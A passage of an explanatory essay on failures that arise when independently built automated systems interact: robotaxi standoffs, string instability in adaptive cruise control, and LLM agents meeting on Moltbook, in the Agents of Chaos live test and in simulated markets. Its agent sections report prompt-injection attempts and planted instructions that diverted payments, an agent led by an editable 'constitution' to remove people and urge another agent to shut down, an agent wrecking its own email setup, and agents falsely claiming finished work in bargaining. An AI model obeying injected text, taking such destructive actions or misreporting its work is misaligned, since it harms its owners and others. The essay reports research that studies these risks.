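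The three-car formula fits a junction or a driveway better than a straight street, where two of the cars would be in a line and the front one couldn't reverse until the one behind it did. If each car independently tries to reverse in 5% of rounds, a single car has a 5% chance of backing out in any given round, but the two cars in a line have only a 0.25% chance of both trying in the same round.

### Why a cautious rule can pass its tests

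A company might seem foolish to ship a car that advances only 5% of the time. But companies develop their cars among human drivers, where that much caution can work well. If the robotaxi advances with probability *p* and the driver facing it with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one goes is:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Suppose an impatient human advances 70% of the time. Against a robotaxi with *p* at 0.05, the standoff ends with probability 0.015 + 0.665 = 0.68 per round, so it lasts about one and a half rounds on average. A robotaxi that advanced half the time would need two. If most drivers were this impatient, engineers who wanted to clear narrow streets quickly would make the car more cautious, which would also make it less likely to hit anyone. But when two of these cautious cars meet, whether from the same company or from rivals, the standoff lasts ten and a half rounds on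 average.

Herger makes the same point less formally, writing that companies trained these vehicles to deal with erratic human drivers, but other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. The 70% figure and the values of *p* are invented, but the example shows how a car can do well in every test on roads with human drivers and still do badly when it meets a copy of itself.

Fixing this is awkward for rival companies. Suppose Waymo's cars and Tesla's both have *p* at 0.05. If Waymo alone raises its cars to 0.95, the chance of ending a standoff between a Waymo and a Tesla in each round rises to 0.905, and the average standoff lasts about 1.1 rounds. But Tesla's engineers would see the same opportunity, and if both companies ship the change in the same week, the average returns to 10.5 rounds and three-car standoffs get far worse than before.

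A real car's software can take account of how long the car has been waiting, what the other car just did and where the nearest opening is, rather than choosing at random. If a car became slightly more willing to advance after each failed round, its probability of advancing would pass through the useful middle values instead of staying at 0.05. Companies can also ask a person to help. Shaikh reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that staff in the Philippines guide its cars in some situations. In a standoff between rival companies' cars, though, the person helping each car may not know whether the other is about to act.

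### Standoffs and stalls within one fleet

One company's cars can block each other too. A video posted on 6 December 2025 shows three Waymos stuck on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes one car facing uphill that had lightly hit another, which was apparently pulling out of a driveway. Both stopped and blocked the third. Landymore's *Bumper to Bumper* says the third car was about a dozen feet away and had seemingly followed the others down a dead-end street, but InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* says it was heading the opposite way. Reporters working from the same kind of footage disagreed about which way a car was going, which is a good reason to be careful with the Austin videos.

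The case fails the first question because one company designed all three cars, but it otherwise looks much like a standoff between rivals. The cars may also have followed rules that are sensible individually but work badly together, since it is normally right to stop after a collision or behind one.

It can be hard to tell a standoff from two cars that have failed side by side. Wilson's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman who was stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light for 50 minutes. She sat through ten green lights before she called 911. The cars may have been waiting for each other, or both may have lost contact with something they needed. If each would have stopped there without the other, they weren't blocking each other, and this was a common-mode failure.

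The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 looks more clearly like a common-mode failure. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymos sat idle at junctions. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn, so the power cut triggered the same rule in many cars at once. Some of them may then have held up others, but a lone Waymo could also have stalled at a dark signal. In March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, and that incident also involved a single fleet.

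People can also cause a jam on purpose, even when the cars don't misjudge one another. Fortune reported that a prankster in San Francisco got 50 Waymos sent to the same street. Waymo dispatches all of its own cars, so it could limit how many go to one address, but no company could set that limit for the combined fleets of Waymo, Zoox and Tesla.

### Whether rival designs make things worse

The model gives a surprisingly favourable answer for rivals. Take two cars whose average chance of advancing is *m*, with one car at *m* + *d* and the other at *m* − *d*. The chance that exactly one goes works out as:

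2*m*(1 − *m*) + 2*d*²

The second term is never negative, so for a given average, a difference between the cars can only help. An assertive car and a timid one clear the street quickly because they behave differently.

Identical cars may do even worse than the model predicts, because their choices might not be independent. Two cars running the same program on a symmetrical street could both wait three seconds, advance, stop and wait three seconds again. If their choices always match in half of the rounds and are independent in the rest, the chance of ending the standoff in any given round halves. If they match in every round, the standoff never ends. Adding a little randomness to each car's timing would fix this.

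However, rival designs can also differ in their conventions, and this kind of difference does harm. Suppose company 1 programs its cars so that whichever car is heading downhill reverses, while company 2 programs its own so that whichever is nearer to an opening reverses. Either rule works perfectly if both cars follow it. When a car from company 1 meets one from company 2, there are four possibilities:

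| Car 1 is heading | Nearer to an opening | Car 1 | Car 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downhill | Car 1 | Reverses | Waits | Street clears |
| Downhill | Car 2 | Reverses | Reverses | Both back away |
| Uphill | Car 1 | Waits | Waits | Deadlock |
| Uphill | Car 2 | Waits | Reverses | Street clears |

If the four are equally likely, half of these meetings go wrong, although neither company has written a bad rule. The AI drivers that blocked an emergency vehicle in the simulation by Hammond and colleagues clashed in the same way.

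Robotaxis from different companies are less likely to block each other if their designs differ in assertiveness, but more likely to if they follow different conventions. Nobody outside the companies knows enough about the software to say which difference matters more in Austin.

Counting the standoffs in the videos can't settle the question either. A fleet of 250 Waymos has 31,125 possible pairs among its own cars and 25,000 possible pairs with 100 Cybercabs. If every pair were equally likely to meet, and every meeting were equally risky, there would be more standoffs between two Waymos than between a Waymo and a Cybercab. A fair comparison would need the number of meetings of each kind and how many of them blocked the road. Waymo could probably work this out for its own cars, but for mixed meetings it would first have to recognise which of the other cars were driving themselves.

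The stronger reason to worry about rival designs is that standoffs between them are harder to fix. After the December standoff, Waymo could have changed one rule and sent the change to all its cars. After the October one, three companies would have had to compare what their cars detected and agree which should have reversed, or else guess. Messages between cars could help, but only if the companies agreed on what the messages meant.

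The city of Austin could not decide for them either. Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017, The Texas Tribune reported in March 2026, and new state rules were not due to take effect until that May. The Tribune also reported that a Waymo blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin. NHTSA has since documented what it calls a "clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to The Next Web. Only one company's car blocked the Austin ambulance, but if the three cars in the October video had been in its way, its crew might have had to contact three companies to clear the street.

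## Automated cars that amplify each other's braking

Cars can also affect each other badly while moving, even when none of them is a robotaxi. Many ordinary cars now have adaptive cruise control (ACC), which controls the accelerator and brakes while a person steers. The driver chooses a top speed and one of a few following distances. On a clear road, the car holds the chosen speed. Behind a slower car, it measures the distance and adjusts its speed to keep the chosen gap. ACC systems usually define the gap in seconds, so the distance grows with speed. A two-second gap is about 28 metres at 50 km/h and 56 metres at 100 km/h.

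Suppose a line of these cars is on a motorway and the first one briefly slows down. The second reacts a little late, when the gap is already too short, so it has to drop below the first car's speed to open the gap again. The third car then has to slow down even more. Far enough back, cars may stop altogether in what traffic engineers call a phantom jam, which has no visible cause. Human drivers create these jams too.

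### String stability

A line of cars is string stable if a speed change shrinks, or at least doesn't grow, as it passes back through the line. If the first car slows by 10 km/h and each follower slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead, the *n*th follower slows by 10 × 1.1ⁿ km/h. That is about 26 km/h for the tenth follower and 67 km/h for the twentieth. If each follower slowed by only 0.9 times as much as the car ahead, the tenth would slow by about 3.5 km/h.

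For a real car the multiplier depends on how quickly the speed changes. Engineers treat any pattern of slowing and speeding up as a sum of waves, some fast and some slow. For each frequency ω, the follower's gain *G*(ω) is the size of its own speed wave divided by that of the car ahead. A line of such cars is string stable if

|*G*(ω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency ω

The condition fails if a follower amplifies waves at even one frequency, because a long line of cars will keep enlarging any wave of that frequency. The limit can't be lower than 1 because a follower must eventually match any permanent change in speed.

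Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe an ACC car with an equation that, apart from a sensing delay, amounts to this:

acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − *d* − *T* × own speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here *d* is the gap at a standstill, *T* is the desired gap in seconds, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. Without the delay, the condition on *G* works out as:

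*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

At its shortest gap, one of the cars they tested had a *k*₁ of 0.052, a *k*₂ of 0.338 and a *T* of 0.82 seconds. These values make the left side 0.59, far below 2. With the same *k*₁ and *k*₂, the car would need a *T* of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition. Its delay of nearly a second makes that even harder.

This gain differs from the feedback gain of a selling spiral because the disturbance travels down the line of cars and never returns to the one that started it. The second question of the test for an interaction failure is whether each system responded to the other. The answer here is only partly yes, because each car responds to the one ahead but does not affect it. It still seems right to count the result as an interaction failure, since the large dip in speed at the back comes from the reactions of many cars rather than any single one.

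### Tests of production cars

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, one car followed a lead car that changed speed on a schedule, including sudden dips of 6 to 20 mph. They fitted their equation to each model's responses at its shortest and longest gap settings, then checked the fitted equations for string stability. All seven models were string unstable at both settings.

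That result came from equations, so the researchers also tested a line of real cars. Seven cars of one model, all set to the shortest following gap, followed an automated lead car that slowed from 50 mph to 44. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, and the system handed control back to the driver. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph over seven cars, or by a factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted equation had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph, so the equations may understate the problem.

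All those cars were the same model, so the experiment fails the first question of the test, which asks for independently designed systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) mixed brands. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020), in *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments*, describe three rounds of tests with 11 ACC models:

- 493 km on Italian motorways, with two or three cars in a line
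- 641 km on Italian motorways, with five cars
- 833 km on a Swedish test track, with five high-end cars from four makers

The ACC systems typically took around two seconds to respond in normal driving, no faster than an attentive person. Lines of ACC cars amplified the leader's speed changes, but people driving the five cars on the motorway absorbed those changes, probably because a person can look several cars ahead.

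The comparison with human drivers is limited because the JRC's drivers presumably knew they were in an experiment. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) cites several experiments in which human drivers were also string unstable. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers, and they acknowledge that ACC might still amplify disturbances less than people do.

Makridis and colleagues also summarise a trip of almost 500 km on Dutch public roads, in which Knoop and colleagues drove seven partly automated cars in a line. With ACC on in every car, the speed swings were uncomfortable and sometimes risked a rear-end collision.

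The JRC's most detailed experiment took place in Hungary in October 2019. Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, report on ten cars of seven brands, driven in various orders at 30 to 60 km/h. On a nearly flat circular track, a robotic lead car braked and sped up again, and the outcome depended on the gap setting:

| Gap setting | Dip between the second car and the last | Flow lost after a 20 km/h dip (one comparison) |
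|---|---|---|
| Short | More than doubled | 407 cars per hour |
| Medium | Hardly changed | 106 cars per hour |
| Long | Almost halved | 4 cars per hour |

The last column compares how many cars per hour the line carried while slowing down and while speeding up again. Short gaps let a road carry more cars in steady traffic, about 2,000 an hour here, but much of that advantage is lost once a car brakes. Long gaps damp the waves, but the road then carries the fewest cars.

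The good result for long gaps did not hold on hills. On a second track, a change of slope was enough to start a wave even when the lead car held an almost constant speed. In one run with short gaps, the first car slowed only to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. Lines with long gaps did better but still amplified the disturbance overall. Nobody crashed in either set of tests, although drivers or automatic emergency brakes had to intervene several times.

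Differences in gap length may explain why Ciuffo and colleagues' flat-track result seems to contradict that of Gunter and colleagues, who found every model unstable even at its longest gap. The fitted equations put the American cars' longest gaps at roughly 2 to 2.5 seconds at 55 mph, while the long setting in Hungary could exceed 4 seconds at 30 km/h. Both results fit the view that ACC can damp waves if it leaves enough room, and that many cars leave too little on a fast road.

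### The trial near Nashville

A few cars that shrink a braking wave can make up for a larger number that amplify it, because each car multiplies the size of the wave. If seven cars each multiply it by 1.1 and three others each multiply it by 0.8, the whole line multiplies it by 1.1⁷ × 0.8³, or almost exactly 1.

An earlier experiment on a ring-shaped track had shown this with a single automated car. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), human drivers produced a steady stop-and-go wave within about 90 seconds. When the automated car's controller took over, the wave soon disappeared, fuel use fell by 43% and hard braking fell by 98%. The wave came back when a person resumed driving.

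In November 2022 a research consortium tried the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, with 100 cars that drove 22,752 miles over five days. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, explain how the system worked:

1. A central program estimated traffic speeds along the road. It used reports that the test cars sent every second and commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old.
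2. It calculated a smoother pattern of speeds and sent each car a target over the mobile phone network.
3. A small computer in the car combined the target with what it knew about its surroundings and adjusted the car's own ACC. On 97 of the cars it did this by electronically "pressing" the cruise-control buttons, which changed the speed setting and switched between gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds.

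The fleet consisted of Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. Trade secrets and design differences ruled out a uniform connection to all three, and on some cars the team couldn't even read the distance to the car ahead. Working through the buttons avoided much of this problem and kept each maker's safety features in place. Employees of General Motors, Nissan and Toyota co-wrote the paper, so rival makers can cooperate on this problem when somebody organises it. But one team controlled the added software in every car, so the trial is a poor guide to how three makers' own wave-damping programs would interact.

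The team chose its software by simulating two versions of the central program and 12 of the in-car controller. The main controller had learned by trial and error in a simulator based on 772 km of recorded driving. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a controller developed for this road cut fuel use by over 15% in simulated traffic with large waves.

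On the real road, the team reported smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers (*Teaching Cars to Drive*, 2025). This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the ring test, because researchers couldn't rerun the same Nashville rush hour without the 100 test cars. On the ring, they could switch the controller off and watch the wave return. The team also expected the test cars to make up only 1 to 3% of traffic, with 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles around each one (*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, 2023). Drivers could change lanes to pass the test cars, which was impossible on the ring.

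### Whether newer cars behave better

The newest cars in the JRC's tests were 2019 models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of driver-assistance systems from 2025 or 2026, or of a line of robotaxis. The 2025 review relies on the older experiments and reaches the same conclusion, that short gaps tend to amplify waves and long ones tend to damp them. The finding therefore holds for the generation of cars that researchers tested, many of which will be on the road for years, but we can only guess whether it applies to a current Tesla or Waymo.

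Better hardware alone may not help. The JRC team had expected electric cars to be more stable because their motors respond faster, but in Hungary they were no more stable than the others. Monitoring two vehicles ahead is more promising. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, found that a car that does this by radar can be string stable in a wide range of conditions, without any messages between cars.

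*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) shows that stop-and-go waves were still common on the same Nashville interstate in 2024, based on nine weeks of weekday-morning recordings from 276 cameras. The cameras can't detect whether a car's ACC is on, so the recordings can't be used to measure how much ACC contributes to the waves.

### Why testing one car misses the problem

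Testing an ACC car alone can't reveal amplification, because the car just holds its set speed. Testing it behind one other car reveals only a little more. If each car amplifies a dip in speed by a factor of 1.23, a 6 mph dip in the car ahead becomes a 7.4 mph dip in the car under test. The passenger barely notices the extra 1.4 mph, and the car keeps a safe distance and soon returns to its set gap. Engineers who wanted a safe and comfortable car would have good reason to approve it.

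The increase from 6 to 7.4 is a warning, but only to someone who asks what happens seven cars later. Even asking may not be enough, since Gunter and colleagues carefully measured pairs of cars and still predicted too mild an effect for the real line. In mixed traffic, how the line behaves also depends on other makers' cars, whose software is secret.

Drivers and carmakers have little reason to fix this themselves. A longer gap mostly benefits the people behind, while the driver who chooses it has other cars cutting in. On Italian motorways, the JRC's own researchers set their cars to the shortest gap to avoid this. The law also did not require string stability when Ciuffo and colleagues wrote in 2021, because regulators treated ACC as a comfort feature under the driver's responsibility. The first United Nations regulation on automated driving, adopted in 2020 for a system that keeps a car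 in its lane at up to 60 km/h, did set a minimum gap, but it was about as short as the gaps of the cars that had failed in Hungary.

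## What has happened when LLM agents meet

There is less evidence about LLM agents than about adaptive cruise control, which researchers have tested with ten cars in a line, because LLM agents are much newer. The evidence comes from agents in everyday use, live experiments with real email accounts and chat channels, and simulations. In each case it matters whether the agents came from different vendors, because a company can fix its own agents but not a competitor's.

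News coverage from September to early December 2026 doesn't seem to include a well-documented case of agents from two companies causing harm by reacting to each other.

One likely reason is that few companies connect their agents on purpose, as Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026. The online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups they consulted described two main uses. Employees use agents for coding, research and scheduling, where someone can check the result. Customers deal with tightly restricted agents that process documents or answer questions from a handbook. A restricted system may contain several agents, but each usually hands the whole case to the next and stops, so they have little chance to react to each other.

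Some agents do meet by accident. Two employees' assistants may edit the same document or calendar, each responding to the other's changes. But both assistants work for the same employer, who can switch either one off.

The lack of recorded incidents is only weak evidence that none have happened. When two companies' agents misunderstand each other, each company logs only its own half of the exchange. For example, the buyer sees a late delivery and the seller sees a complaint, and neither has an obvious reason to suspect the agents.

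Attacks on agents are better documented. Reid and colleagues mention confirmed incidents involving malicious "skill" files, which people download to teach their agents new tasks. These attacks differ from interaction failures because the attacker's software is meant to do harm, but like spoofing in the E-mini market, they exploit how other people's programs react.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

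Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit but meant only for AI agents, is probably the largest public meeting place for agents. Agents post and comment through a programming interface while people mostly watch, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). Meta bought the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of how agents behave there.

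Many of the agents on Moltbook share an owner, so they are less independent than they appear. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per person. A thousand agents with the same opinion may therefore reflect one person's instructions.

People may also have written some of the posts themselves. For a time, a security flaw let anyone change an existing post without logging in. *Form Without Function* cites another report, by the security company Wiz, that calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control".

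It is also unclear how much the agents respond to each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* suggests either that Moltbook is a thin imitation of human social media, with little sustained exchange, or that agents have social behaviour that looks very different from human conversation. If the first explanation is right, much of the activity fails the second question of the test for an interaction failure (did each system respond to the other?).

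On Moltbook, the top 10% of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions, and a small group starts an exceptionally large number of them, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). A harmful instruction in a popular agent's post could therefore reach many other agents.

A risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam, which Reid and colleagues summarise, found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant such instructions for other agents in Moltbook content. Sixty were duplicate posts from one account. This kind of attack generally hides commands in text that an agent would otherwise treat as information, for instance to make it promote a post or misuse its access to other systems.

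The 506 attempts are good evidence that people or agents were trying to control other agents on a public site. The figure doesn't show how many agents obeyed, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many posts appeared in those 72 hours.

### Six agents on two companies' models

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed live experiment. Its six agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messaging services, files and other tools. The agents could run commands on their own virtual machines, keep notes between sessions and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

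Four of the agents, called Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two groups used separate chat servers, and every reported case of these agents affecting each other was between agents in the same group. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how the two companies' models interact.

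The case closest to a feedback loop began when a researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, which is close to telling them never to stop. After nine days they were still talking and had used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

That averages fewer than 300 tokens an hour, or perhaps 200 words, so the waste was small. More worryingly, neither agent ended the conversation. Instead, they took on a new project, a set of rules for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. The loop passes the second and third questions because each agent responded to the other and neither could have kept up the conversation alone. It fails the first because one lab had set up both agents with the same software and model.

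The researchers staged this loop because they thought they had already seen one. In the earlier episode, Ash and Flux seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their alarmed owner shut Flux down. It then turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. This is a good reason to ask for the full logs before believing that agents kept a conversation going on their own.

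In another test, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux. It began posting its source code in the channel so that the two could compare. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it, and the confusion ended after about six minutes without human help.

Agents also passed bad instructions to each other. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. Rules the researcher added later led Ash to remove people from the server and to email Flux to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the document with Jarvis without being asked. But in a different test, an agent refused every request to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents.

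At least once, an agent from outside the lab reacted to one of the six, Ash. Ash had wrecked its own email setup to protect a researcher's secret, then described the episode on Moltbook. A day later the team heard that someone else's agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The model behind that agent is unknown, and the post has since disappeared. The accusation did no obvious harm, but it is an example of one owner's agent publicly judging another's based on a misleading account.

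Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so they didn't try to measure how often these failures occur. People also started most of what the agents did. The agents rarely acted on a schedule, partly because the scheduling feature was unreliable. The study shows that agents can lead each other astray when someone sets them up to do it, but not that they do so in ordinary use.

### Buying and selling in a simulated market

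Simulations allow many more agents to meet. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built by Microsoft. A buying agent receives a request, such as one for crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches a list of businesses, exchanges messages with their selling agents, receives offers and pays for one. The larger version has 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which sell either Mexican food or home repairs.

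The researchers score each purchase by how much the customer gains from it:

utility = value × fit − price

Each customer's score is the fit of the purchase times its value, minus the price paid. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $15 on average, its value is $30, so a customer who gets the right meal for $14 gains $16. A customer who pays $12 at a restaurant without the live music they asked for loses $12. Consumer welfare is the sum of all the customers' scores.

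When the researchers gave each buying agent the three best matches, the better models came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o as the buyer's model, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its customers still ended up worse off.

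One cause may be that buying agents tend to accept the first offer they receive. In one test reported in *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary on Microsoft Research's website, three offers arrived in turn. GPT-4o took the first every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%. Bansal and colleagues say that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

That range is imprecise. The reported percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 purchases. Accepting the first offer also may not have hurt the customers much. A similar test of search order used three identical businesses, and if this one did too, they lost nothing by it. The drop in welfare with longer search results is better evidence of harm.

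If real shopping agents behaved this way, sellers would have good reason to invest in faster replies instead of better food. That would be an interaction failure, because the buyers' habit and the sellers' response would together serve customers badly. But this is a prediction. The experiment didn't show sellers competing on speed, because the simulated sellers didn't learn from earlier sales.

The researchers also let some businesses cheat with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as instructions to the buyer's software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business.

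An agent that resists manipulation in a small market may not resist it in a larger network. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports that in the company's later experiments with larger networks, even GPT-5 struggled and single malicious messages spread.

Magentic Marketplace is closer than Agents of Chaos to the future many companies expect, in which customers and businesses both use agents. But Microsoft's team wrote the agents on both sides, and the paper reports results for each model separately, without describing a market where competing vendors' agents met. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

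### Overfishing and bad-faith bargaining

In Microsoft's market, customers who chose badly mostly hurt only themselves. Agents can do more damage to each other when they share something they can use up. In GovSim, an earlier test of this by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language models share a fishery, a pasture or an environment they can pollute. Reid and colleagues report that under neutral instructions the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although they could have made it last.

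For example, suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and the lake refills, so they can keep fishing forever.

If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain and grow back to 80. The next month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake, bringing their total catch to 160 tonnes. The more careful group would have caught 200 tonnes after four months and could keep fishing.

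One careful agent can't prevent this. If it takes 10 tonnes a month while the other four take 12 each, the lake still runs out in the third month. Any one of these agents could take 12 tonnes a month forever if it fished alone, so testing a single agent wouldn't reveal the problem.

Telling every agent to preserve the fish stock may work better with newer models than with the older ones in GovSim, but Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may still balance this month's catch against next year's differently from its owner. Competition also makes restraint harder, because a company whose agents hold back loses fish to companies whose agents don't.

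Simulated traders have also bargained in bad faith. An agent may misstate its position to get a deal, for example by falsely claiming to have finished a job. It may also act honestly until a large deal comes along and then break its word. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and others in which more capable agents got significantly better results when negotiating with other agents. A customer with a cheap agent may therefore do badly against a company with an expensive one.

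In these experiments, individual agents bargained with each other, so we can't infer from the results whether a market full of LLM traders would produce a selling spiral like the one in 2010. Simulated sellers in the pricing experiments kept prices high without being instructed to, but that is a stable outcome, unlike a crash.

### When every buyer chooses the same seller

A market can also become unstable because its buyers react too similarly. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical market in which shopping agents keep chasing the lowest price. Their example has no figures, so the figures here are invented.

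Three companies, A, B and C, sell the same insurance policy, and 9,000 customers use agents that choose the cheapest seller every month. Each company wants 3,000 customers. At the end of each month, its pricing software adds $1 to the price for every 1,000 customers above that number and subtracts $1 for every 1,000 below it.

| Month | A's price | B's price | C's price | All 9,000 customers choose |
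|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99 | $100 | $101 | A |
| 2 | $105 | $97 | $98 | B |
| 3 | $102 | $103 | $95 | C |
| 4 | $99 | $100 | $101 | A |

In the first month, A has 6,000 too many customers and raises its price by $6. B and C have no customers, so each cuts its price by $3. B is now the cheapest, so every customer moves to B. By the fourth month the prices are back where they started, and the cycle repeats until someone changes a rule.

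The customers pay an average of $97, which is less than the $100 they would pay if they were evenly divided and prices stayed level. The companies suffer first, because each has 9,000 customers in one month and none in the next two. Each must either keep far too many staff or serve people badly when they all arrive. If moving a customer also costs $10 in paperwork, the companies spend more than three times what the customers save, and will eventually have to raise prices to recover the money.

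Even if the companies change their prices by only 10 cents per 1,000 customers, the market settles into the same cycle after three months, with prices always within 50 cents of $100. All 9,000 customers still move every month, because their agents respond to a 10-cent difference as strongly as to a $10 one.

Changing the buyers' agents works better. If the customers start evenly divided and their agents switch only to save more than $5, no one switches. If a random tenth of the agents compare prices each month, A gains 600 customers in the first month instead of 6,000, and its price rises by 60 cents instead of $6.

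One customer moving to A changes A's price by only a tenth of a cent, so a shopping agent tested alone would look excellent. Problems arise when thousands of customers use agents that follow the same rule, even if the agents come from different vendors.

LLM agents are not known to have caused a cycle like this in any real market. In Microsoft's simulation, buyers tended to take the first offer instead of the lowest price, which would have sent them all to the fastest seller. That would also overload one company, but the buyers might not leave if it raised its price.

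### Circular replies and words with two meanings

Agents from different companies could also pass work back and forth without finishing it. Suppose a retailer's agent passes claims for damaged parcels to the courier's agent, which handles small claims but returns any above $50. A customer claiming for a $60 lamp would get no refund while the claim changed hands 43,200 times a day, at two seconds per hand-off.

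Both rules make sense in an office where a clerk would notice the same claim coming back. A limit of five hand-offs would also catch the repeat, but only if the claim carried a count that both companies' software updated. Circular exchanges already happen inside single systems. Shapira and colleagues cite research by Cemri and others that found them in seven frameworks for building groups of agents.

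Misunderstandings can be harder to notice, because there is no continuing activity to reveal them. For example, a buyer's agent orders a part with Friday as the "deadline", meaning the day it must arrive. The supplier's agent reads that field as the day to send it. Delivery takes three days, so the part arrives on Monday. The message is valid, both agents record a success, and each has done what its owner wanted.

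Two agents in the Agents of Chaos study, Doug and Mira, had a similar problem even though they used the same model. Doug had learned to download research papers and explained the method to Mira as if their machines were set up the same way. But Mira's machine had no browser, and the website blocked the download. The agents could see the failure and discuss it, so they found another address that worked. With the late part, nobody knows there is a problem until Monday.

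Some failures look like misunderstandings between agents but come from one company's system. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware, then reduces the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A program in the Amazon outage made the same mistake of relying on an out-of-date check. The buyer's company could fix its agent alone, by making it check the limit again before it commits.

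### When competitors use the same model

A few large providers supply much of the language model market. Researchers call heavy reliance on one model, or on a few similar ones, a monoculture.

A shared model should help when agents need to do the same thing. In the emergency-vehicle simulation by Hammond and colleagues, identical drivers blocked the road far less often than drivers with conflicting conventions. Two agents on the same model may also be more likely to interpret "deadline" in the same way. Groups of language models can develop conventions among themselves, according to a study by Ashery and others that Reid and colleagues cite, but the groups also developed strong collective biases.

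The same similarity is harmful when agents need to spread out, as in the insurance example, or catch each other's mistakes. Suppose two companies' agents check the same invoices, and each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the fraudulent invoices get past both. If the second agent misses half of the ones the first missed, 5% get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% do, and the second check adds nothing.

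An agent can also fail because of its provider. In the Agents of Chaos study, Quinn's answers repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when they touched on politically sensitive subjects such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues trace this to Moonshot AI's service, not to how they had set up the agent. If many companies' agents relied on that service, they might all stop at the same subjects, and none of the companies could fix it.

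Still, two agents running on the same model don't always act alike. A researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed, although both used Claude Opus 4.6. When the two agents later discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Doug's caution spread to Mira, whereas people usually fear that agents will make each other less cautious.

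A researcher then emailed both agents, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message, and each treated the other's verdict as support. But this agreement was less reassuring than the previous one, because they had confirmed the owner's identity by messaging the chat account that the email said was compromised. If the warning had been true, the impostor could have given the same answer, and both agents would have been wrong for the same reason.

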